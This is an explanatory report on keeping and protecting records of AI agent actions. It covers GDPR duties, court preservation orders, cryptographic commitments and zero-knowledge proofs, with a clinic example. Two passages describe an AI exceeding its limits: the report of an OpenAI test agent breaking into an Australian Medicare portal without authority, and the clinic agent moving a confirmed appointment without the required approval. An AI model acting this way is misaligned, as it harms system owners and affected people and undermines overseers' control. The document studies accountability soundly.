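The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the clinic's logs regardless of how the AI Act classifies the agent. It protects anyone whom the data identify, so Ms A and Mr B have rights under it although neither used the agent. Three of its rules pull against full records:

- Data minimisation (Article 5): an organisation may process only the personal data necessary for its purpose.
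- Storage limitation (Article 5): it may not keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires.
- Erasure (Article 17): a person can have their data deleted in certain circumstances, for instance when the organisation no longer needs them.

Health data have additional protection, and most of what the clinic's agent reads is health data.

The clinic keeps the record so that it can find out later what its agent did, and it would have to justify keeping the names of the 58 patients who had nothing to do with the move. It might argue that an investigator would want to see the calendar exactly as the agent saw it, for example if a display error had made confirmed appointments look provisional. But that is a better reason to keep the layout and status of the appointments than to keep the patients' names and their reasons for visiting.

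Ms A could ask the clinic to erase the transcript's copy of her note. The clinic could refuse if the law required it to keep the copy or if it needed the copy for a legal claim. A threat from Mr B to sue would probably justify a refusal, but a refusal would be harder to defend if nobody had complained. If an append-only log contains the note itself, such requests are difficult to carry out.

The GDPR also gives the clinic a reason to keep records, because Article 5 requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. If the clinic deleted every trace of the agent's work, it could not show that the agent had opened only the notes it needed.

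The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk agents to keep logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer therefore can't assume that the Act permits it to keep everything for six months.

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend the GDPR. Its full title, given in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), names the three regulations it changes: the AI Act and the regulations on aviation safety and machinery. The Omnibus does give organisations more room to process sensitive data when they look for bias, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as extending a legal basis under the GDPR. A log the clinic keeps to investigate complaints has a different purpose.

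A separate European Commission proposal, dated 19 November 2025, would amend the GDPR itself. It would let organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. This could weaken Mr B's position, since he mainly wants to complain about his appointment. This report describes the duties under the GDPR without that change.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

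Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If a decision was fully automated and had legal or similarly significant effects, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had made the assessment and did not want to reveal its method, which it regarded as a trade secret.

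The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. An investigator tests the same kind of counterfactual by rerunning an agent.

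The Court also ruled that an organisation cannot decide for itself to withhold information that would expose trade secrets or other people's data. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A member state cannot decide the outcome in advance by law, so Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

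It is doubtful whether Mr B could rely on this ruling. Nobody approved the move, so the decision was arguably fully automated, but one moved appointment may not have affected him significantly enough for the ruling to apply, unless the delay harmed his health. If he did qualify, the clinic might tell him that he would have kept his slot if his visit had been marked urgent. That answer would be useful if reruns confirmed it, and it would reveal fairly little about Ms A, but it would not explain why any appointment had to move. That part of the reason is in her data, and an authority would have to decide whether Mr B could see it.

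The procedure works only if the clinic still has the full record to give the authority. It is also slow and expensive for a single appointment. It may be useful mainly in disputes over loans, jobs or benefits, where more is at stake.

### ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted

A copyright case in New York shows how little control people may have over a record once it exists. *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI over its use of their articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, and the publishers feared they were losing evidence, because people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete those conversations.

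On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order did not affect ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers, or businesses whose agreements with OpenAI ruled out any storage. OpenAI objected that complying forced it to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations generally ended on 26 September 2025, although it had to keep those it had already saved.

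The parties then argued about how many conversations the publishers could see. The publishers asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations relevant to the publishers' work. On 7 November, Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. She refused, and Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

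The publishers reasonably argued that they needed the apparently irrelevant conversations to judge how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. A sample that OpenAI had filtered with its own search terms could not show what ChatGPT did the rest of the time. The court also relied on the removal of identifying details and on an order restricting who could use the material.

OpenAI's objection was reasonable too. Software can remove names and telephone numbers, but a long conversation about someone's divorce may still identify them, and perhaps their spouse. A spouse who never used ChatGPT had no say in the dispute, and even users had little, since the court turned down one who asked to take part in the case.

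An agent's logs would often reveal more than these conversations do, because the logs also contain what the agent found in e-mails, files and databases. The clinic could promise patients to delete transcripts after a month, but the promise would need an exception for court orders. It would also need to bind the agent's supplier, which may hold its own copy.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. During internal testing, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of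 Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions without a password. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models had no authority for such access and apologises.

| Date (Australian Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal (still 18 June in the United States) |
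| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, first look at the e-mail |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| Nine days after the e-mail | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learn of the breach |
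| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement becomes public |

OpenAI wrote in its e-mail that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) adds that the agent copied non-public health statistics. These were aggregate figures, and the government believes that the agent reached no personal data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. It based this finding on a search of its own records, so outsiders would have to examine the transcript or the server's logs to confirm it.

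OpenAI could describe the breach in this detail only because it had kept a record of the run. It found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Even a service's own log is of little use if nobody examines it. Services Australia had not noticed the breach, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed it might never have come to light without the company's e-mail.

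Good records also did not lead to prompt notice. OpenAI waited almost a month after documenting the breach to give notice, because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. OpenAI has since begun to monitor models in real time during training, and it told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

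On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid AI review. The review recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Infobae overstates this when it reports that companies will have to disclose AI incidents immediately. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government published the recommendations without the findings, so the public can't check the basis for the recommendations.

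### How full should the record be?

The Medicare case strongly supports keeping full records, because nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. When OpenAI stored the run, nobody was looking for a breach of an Australian portal. The first set of transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation was incomplete for a similar reason. OpenAI had searched only for steps it already knew about. A clinic that stored only "appointment moved" could not discover that a display error had misled its agent.

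OpenAI's review also shows how large such a record can become. Information Age reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that the review goes back to November 2025.

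Critics of full records can reply that keeping them creates a continuing danger. Tool results go into the transcript, so OpenAI's copy of the Medicare run presumably contains the files the agent read. If the agent had opened patients' records, the transcript kept as evidence of the breach would have contained a second copy of them.

Thieves already look for health data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier breaches in Australia, including one at the prescription service MediSecure that exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people. Transcripts can also weaken existing protections. The clinic's patient record system may allow only medical staff to open Ms A's note, but an IT technician investigating a fault in the agent could read it in the log. A manager may also find other uses for the log, such as counting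 how many moves each receptionist approves.

Both arguments are sound, but their weight changes with time. Just after a run, nobody can tell whether something went wrong, and any detail the clinic discards is probably lost for good. After several months without a complaint, an investigator is much less likely to need the transcript, but a thief could still learn as much from it.

The Medicare dates give a rough idea of how long to keep records. OpenAI needed about 54 days to find the breach and 83 to report it. Keeping records for six months would have covered both periods, while 30 days would have covered neither. One case is weak evidence for a general rule, though, and OpenAI thought it worth searching much older runs. The right period also depends on what an agent can do. An agent with open internet access can harm people who don't know it exists, so its operator has reason to keep records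 longer than a clinic whose patients usually notice a moved appointment within days.

A few months of records would probably be enough for the clinic to answer most complaints. Storing sixty patients' reasons for visiting in readable form for that long would be much harder to justify, because an investigator might never need more than two of them.

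## Giving an account without exposing private details

The clinic can keep private content, such as sixty patients' reasons for visiting, out of the log without discarding it, and decide separately who may read it and for how long. Six techniques help with this.

| Technique | What the log stores | Who can read the content | What someone can still prove | What the clinic gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
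| Content kept apart | A plain hash of the content | Anyone with access to the separate store, or with a good guess | That the stored content is the original | Secrecy, if the content is easy to guess |
| Salted commitment | A hash of the content and a secret random value | Anyone who receives the content | That the content is the original, given the random value | All proof, if it loses the content or the random value |
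| Encryption to a named auditor | Scrambled content | The auditor | Whatever the auditor confirms | Other readers' ability to check |
| Key destruction | Scrambled content without a key | Nobody | That an entry existed at that place in the log | The content, permanently |
| Selective disclosure | A separate commitment for each field | Each reader, for the fields they receive | That those fields are original | The context in the other fields |
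| Separate identifiers | A different identifier at each service | No change | Which records belong together, given the linking key | Easy matching of records |

### Hashes, salts and commitments

The simplest technique is to log only a hash of the content and keep the content elsewhere. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future record formats to allow this for conversations, and they recommend it for the results of tool calls.

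But a hash gives little protection to content that someone can guess. Suppose the log contains the hash of Ms A's birth date. A hundred years contain only about 36,500 dates, so a reader with an ordinary computer could hash every one and find the match in less than a second. If staff pick the reason for a visit from a menu, the reason would be even easier to find.

A salt prevents this. It is a random value *s* that the software hashes together with the content *m*:

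c = H(s, m)

A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every salt with just one birth date would take about 10¹⁹ years. The salt must stay secret, and each item in the log needs its own. If the clinic used one salt for the whole log, anyone who received it to check their own birth date could use it to guess everybody else's.

The value *c* is a commitment, since it fixes the content without revealing it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) compares a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope. An organisation can publish the commitment, even in a newspaper, and later reveal the content and the salt to a court. The court can then recompute *c* to check that nobody has changed the content since.

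A commitment does not ensure that anyone will open it. The clinic could lose the salt, refuse to hand it over or commit to nonsense. A court would then know that something was wrong but not what, although it could assume that the missing content would have counted against the clinic.

The clinic should also send each commitment to an outsider at the time of the run, before anybody has complained. Otherwise, because a model's output is partly random, the clinic could rerun its agent until it got a flattering transcript and then commit to that one. Kroll and colleagues describe the same trick with computerised lotteries.

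### Deleting content without breaking the chain

Suppose record 2 in the clinic's hash chain contains a commitment to Ms A's note, while a separate store holds the agent's copy of the note and the salt. The chain's hashes cover the commitment but not the note, so the clinic can delete the copy and the salt without changing record 2, and every later hash still matches. If the chain had contained the note itself, deleting it would have broken the chain from that record onwards.

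The clinic has to delete the salt because Ms A's medical file still contains the original note. Anyone with both the salt and the note could recompute the commitment and confirm that the agent had read the note. Deleting the salt prevents this, but the clinic can then no longer prove what the agent read.

Key destruction works similarly. The clinic encrypts the content and later deletes the key, which also makes any forgotten backup of the encrypted content unreadable. Each patient needs a separate key, because with one key for the whole transcript, the clinic couldn't erase Ms A's note without destroying the evidence about Mr B. If an auditor can also decrypt the content, the clinic can't complete the deletion alone.

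The encrypted text remains, however, and someone may learn to break the encryption in twenty years. Some commitments avoid this risk completely. One standard scheme computes

C = gᵐhʳ

where *g* and *h* are public values in a suitable mathematical group, *m* is a number that represents the content, and *r* is random. For any other content there is some value of *r* that gives the same *C*, so even unlimited computing power cannot reveal which content was the real one. Cryptographers call such a scheme perfectly hiding. The drawback is that someone with enough computing power could find one of those other values and pass off false content as the original. No commitment scheme can be perfect in both respects, so whoever designs a log that must last for decades has to decide whether privacy or proof matters more.

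### Do European authorities accept this as erasure?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted its final guidance on blockchains on 7 July 2026. Blockchains are hash chains that several parties maintain together, so they raise the same problem as other hash chains when someone asks for personal data to be erased. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), an organisation can satisfy an erasure request by making the remaining data anonymous. What stays on the chain must not identify the person directly, and the organisation must erase any other data that could reasonably be used to identify them. The remaining entry is then meaningless by itself, but readers can still use it to verify the rest of the chain.

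The EDPB is most positive about perfectly hiding commitments, which it considers useless to anyone trying to learn the content once the organisation has deleted that content and the random value. It is more cautious about the other methods because encrypted data remain personal data, as do salted hashes while the salt exists. Deleting the key or salt helps only if nobody has leaked it or broken the algorithm.

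The guidance is partly inconsistent. One passage recommends storing a keyed hash on the chain as proof that data existed, but a later one advises against putting hashed personal data there at all. The EDPB (2025) was also more confident in its plain-language summary of the draft, which stated that the proof alone can't identify anyone after the deletion. The final text stresses how difficult this is in practice and recommends other tools for organisations that don't need such strong integrity.

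Part of the guidance does not apply to chains that one organisation runs for itself, like the clinic's, although the EDPB suggests that the same safeguards could be useful there. Deleting the note would not make the entry anonymous if record 2 still contained Ms A's patient number.

### Showing some fields and linking some records

Encrypting content to a named auditor suits material that almost nobody should see. The clinic encrypts Ms A's note with the auditor's public key, so its own IT staff cannot read the note in the log. But if the auditor loses the private key, nobody can read the log's copy of the note.

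Selective disclosure is useful when several people each need to see only part of a record. The record of the move might have six fields: the time, the old slot, the new slot, the approval, the patient who received the old slot, and the reason. The calendar service signs six commitments, one for each field. The clinic can later give Mr B the first four values with their salts, and software can check them against the signed commitments. He would know that two more fields exist but learn nothing about their content.

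The clinic could not change "approval: none" to "approval: yes" without failing the check. But it could leave out the approval field and disclose only the harmless ones, so someone other than the clinic should decide which fields an affected person always receives. The method also works poorly for the agent's reasoning, where a single sentence may mention both Ms A's illness and Mr B's appointment.

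Separate identifiers make it harder for outsiders to assemble a patient's history from several services. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service its own identifier where services do not need to match records themselves. The clinic could compute these as

ID = H(k, trace identifier, name of service)

where *k* is a secret key. The calendar and the mail server would then hold values that look unrelated, and an investigator with *k* could still match them. If the clinic lost *k*, investigators would be back to matching entries by time and login.

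### What metadata still gives away

Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that registering even a bare hash in a public log shows that an interaction took place and when. Identifiers passed between organisations also show roughly how large a task was, how its steps branched, and who took part earlier. People already use such data from ordinary computer systems to profile accounts and prepare attacks.

One proposal is for an organisation to replace the list of earlier participants with an opaque identifier before a request leaves its systems. Only the organisation's own audit store would record which participants the identifier stands for. An outside laboratory that received a request from a clinic's agent would not learn which receptionist had started it.

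The clinic could also publish one Merkle root each evening instead of registering every action. This would hide the number of actions and their times from outsiders. The evidence would be weaker, however, because an evening root proves only that the records existed by the evening. Someone at the clinic could change the record of a move at 09:14 at any point before the root was published.

### Why redacted text can still identify people

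Investigators sometimes need to share the text itself, for example to show how an agent reasoned. Software can replace names, dates and telephone numbers with markers, but it must be extremely accurate to protect everyone in a long transcript. Suppose a transcript contains 300 identifying details about patients, and the software has an independent 99% chance of finding each one. It will miss three on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

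Removing every name would not be enough either. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, define data as anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) lists three tests in the draft: whether someone can single out one person's record, link it to other information, or infer facts that identify the person. For example, anyone in the waiting room could link the sentence "[NAME] has started chemotherapy and needs Thursday at 10:00" to the patient, because only she has that slot. Removing the time would protect her better, but would also hide the connection with Mr B's appointment.

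Language models make this kind of linking easier, because they can compare thousands of transcripts with public information, which no person would have time to do. The number of names removed is therefore a poor measure of safety. The clinic would get a better measure by having a model on its own computers try to identify the patients in a sample of redacted transcripts.

According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026), for data to be legally anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero. A reader's contractual promise not to identify anyone carries less weight than a legal prohibition, so the clinic could not make a weakly redacted transcript anonymous just by having researchers sign an agreement.

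Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who reads it. *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), explains that data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another, and that the EDPB's draft takes account of a September 2025 Court of Justice ruling. A redacted transcript might be anonymous for a researcher abroad but not for Mr B, who may have seen who took his place.

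### Proving that someone followed a rule

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A woman who sees colours can always tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. The man becomes convinced that the balls differ but never learns which one is red. Practical systems use mathematical tests instead, and many save the results in a file that others can check later.

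*Accountable Algorithms* applies this to automated decisions. An organisation publishes separate commitments to its decision policy, the inputs in a particular case, and the outcome. It then proves that applying the committed policy to the committed inputs gives the committed outcome. The public can check the proof without seeing the policy or anybody's data. If someone challenges the outcome, a court can still order the organisation to open all three commitments.

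The clinic could write its approval rule as such a policy. For each properly approved move, it could then prove, without naming the patients, that a staff member had approved it. It could not produce a valid proof for Mr B's move, because nobody had approved it. A missing proof would be informative only if the clinic had to publish one for every move. Better still, the calendar could require a proof before accepting any move.

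Researchers have begun to build such systems for agents. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) presents a proof of concept in which a prover shows that a particular agent's request satisfied a policy in a given context, while keeping some of the evidence private. In the clinic, the prover could withhold the name of the person who approved the move. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a working gateway for proofs about the data that agents exchange. It credits an earlier system, Aegis, with the idea of proving that agents' private data complies with a policy.

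The gateway's proofs do not establish that the committed data are true. If a doctor had attached the urgent note to the wrong patient, the clinic could still produce a valid proof that the patient had an urgent note. The policy may also be bad. Kroll and colleagues similarly point out that software can be verified to match its specification exactly even if the specification is unlawful.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals the statement it proves. A proof that the patient who took Mr B's slot had an urgent medical need would leave out her name and diagnosis, but he would still learn that her need was urgent.

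### What proofs about language models cost

These proofs concern rules and data. Proving that a particular language model produced a particular output is much harder, because the proof must cover billions of calculations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388.3 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The proof was only 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check.

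Longer outputs take longer to prove. *DiFR* (2025) gives a proving time of 803 seconds for one pass through Llama-2-13B, and repeats an estimate that proving 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. The estimate multiplies the time for one pass by 2,000, so a prover that handled many tokens together might be much faster.

Methods that need less computation provide less privacy or certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a method in which the prover commits to all the intermediate values of a computation and then reveals those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds, but the proof was about 3.4 megabytes and revealed some of the model's activations and weights. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many machines can work at once. Its proofs were about 6.9 kilobytes per layer, but the models were much narrower than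 those that usually run agents.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) replaces a proof of the model's computation with a rerun. Someone reruns the model on the recorded input, then proves to one chosen auditor that the old and new outputs are sufficiently similar, without revealing either one. The similarity proof takes about 73,000 elementary constraints for an output of 4,000 characters, compared with roughly 10 billion for a proof of the model's computation. However, it shows only that the prover has two similar texts. A dishonest prover could invent one text and copy it, so the auditor has to trust whoever does the rerun.

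Even a complete proof would not explain why the agent moved Mr B. With staff approval, the agent would comply with the clinic's policy whether it chose him because of Ms A's illness or because his name came first in the list. A proof of the model's computation would show that this model produced this output from this input, but not which part of the input mattered. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) similarly distinguishes proving that a model ran correctly from proving that its claims have a basis in evidence, since a model can run correctly and still give a wrong answer.

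In principle, a proof could cover a counterfactual. *Accountable Algorithms* suggests proving that a person's credit score would have been the same if their gender had been different. The clinic could likewise try to prove the results of its 100 reruns with and without the note. At zkLLM's speed for the small model, proving one inference from each rerun would take almost 11 hours, and a real rerun needs many inferences. For now, letting a trusted person look at the reruns is far more practical.

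### What each person could learn about the move

Most of what Mr B wants to know does not depend on Ms A's data. The clinic can tell him exactly what happened to his appointment and that nobody approved it. It can also give him the part of the reason that is not confidential.

| Reader | What they could learn | What they could check | What they would not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr B | When the agent moved his appointment, the approval rule, the missing approval, who is responsible and how to complain | The fields about his own appointment | Who received the slot and why |
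| Receptionist | What the agent did with her request, and that she did not ask it to move Mr B | The record of her request and approvals | Notes about patients outside the task |
| Clinic | The full sequence of events and the results of the reruns | The whole log | The text of the note, except for staff who may read medical files |
| Independent investigator | Everything relevant, including the note and the agent's reasoning | The commitments, the outside services' records and the reruns | Other patients' details, unless they turn out to matter |
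| The public | How many confirmed appointments the agent moved without approval in a year, and what the clinic changed | The investigator's signed statement | Individual cases |

The clinic might write to Mr B:

> Our scheduling agent moved your confirmed appointment to make room for someone else. Our rules require a staff member to approve such a move, and nobody did. We are responsible for that mistake. We never discuss another person's circumstances, but an independent reviewer can examine the reason and tell you whether it justified the move.

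The clinic should use the same wording about other people's circumstances in every such letter, because wording used only when somebody was ill would reveal the illness. The published figure should cover a whole year, since a monthly count of one could point to Mr B.

### Can someone else check on Mr B's behalf?

Critics of tiered access can object that Mr B still has to take somebody's word for the reason. A clinic that had moved him as a favour to a friend could send him the same letter. Tiered access also gives the least information to the people the agent affected without asking, and almost all of it to the organisation that made the mistake.

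The usual solution is for an independent investigator to read the full record and verify it for Mr B. This works only if the clinic cannot prepare a special version for the investigator. If the e-mail about the move had included a 32-byte commitment to the record, Mr B could give the commitment to the investigator, who would check that it matched the record the clinic produced. The investigator would still have to compare the record with the services' own records, because the commitment does not show that the record was true to begin with.

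The reader also has to be independent in practice. OpenAI set the questions for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and could edit the published result. Mr B should be able to add his own question, and the reader should be free to tell him if the clinic withheld something. Even a simple answer can reveal private details. If the clinic's policy accepts only medical urgency as a reason, telling Mr B that the reason was valid would reveal that the other patient was seriously ill. The answer protects her privacy only if the policy also accepts other reasons, such as a double booking.

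A full review of every moved appointment would cost too much, but an investigator could examine a random sample. If 5% of the moves had no acceptable reason, a sample of 60 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The sample would show whether the clinic's explanations are generally honest. Mr B's appointment might not be in it, so he should also be able to request a review of his own move.

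The objection therefore remains partly correct. Mr B can check for himself what happened and whether the record contains an approval, but to learn why the agent did it, he has to trust a person. Trusting an outsider with no stake in the result is much better than trusting the clinic, provided he can get one to look. *Right to History* proposes that people should be entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware. Here that right would belong to the clinic, because it owns the computer. Mr B needs the right to have an independent person examine the record, even if he may never read all of it himself.
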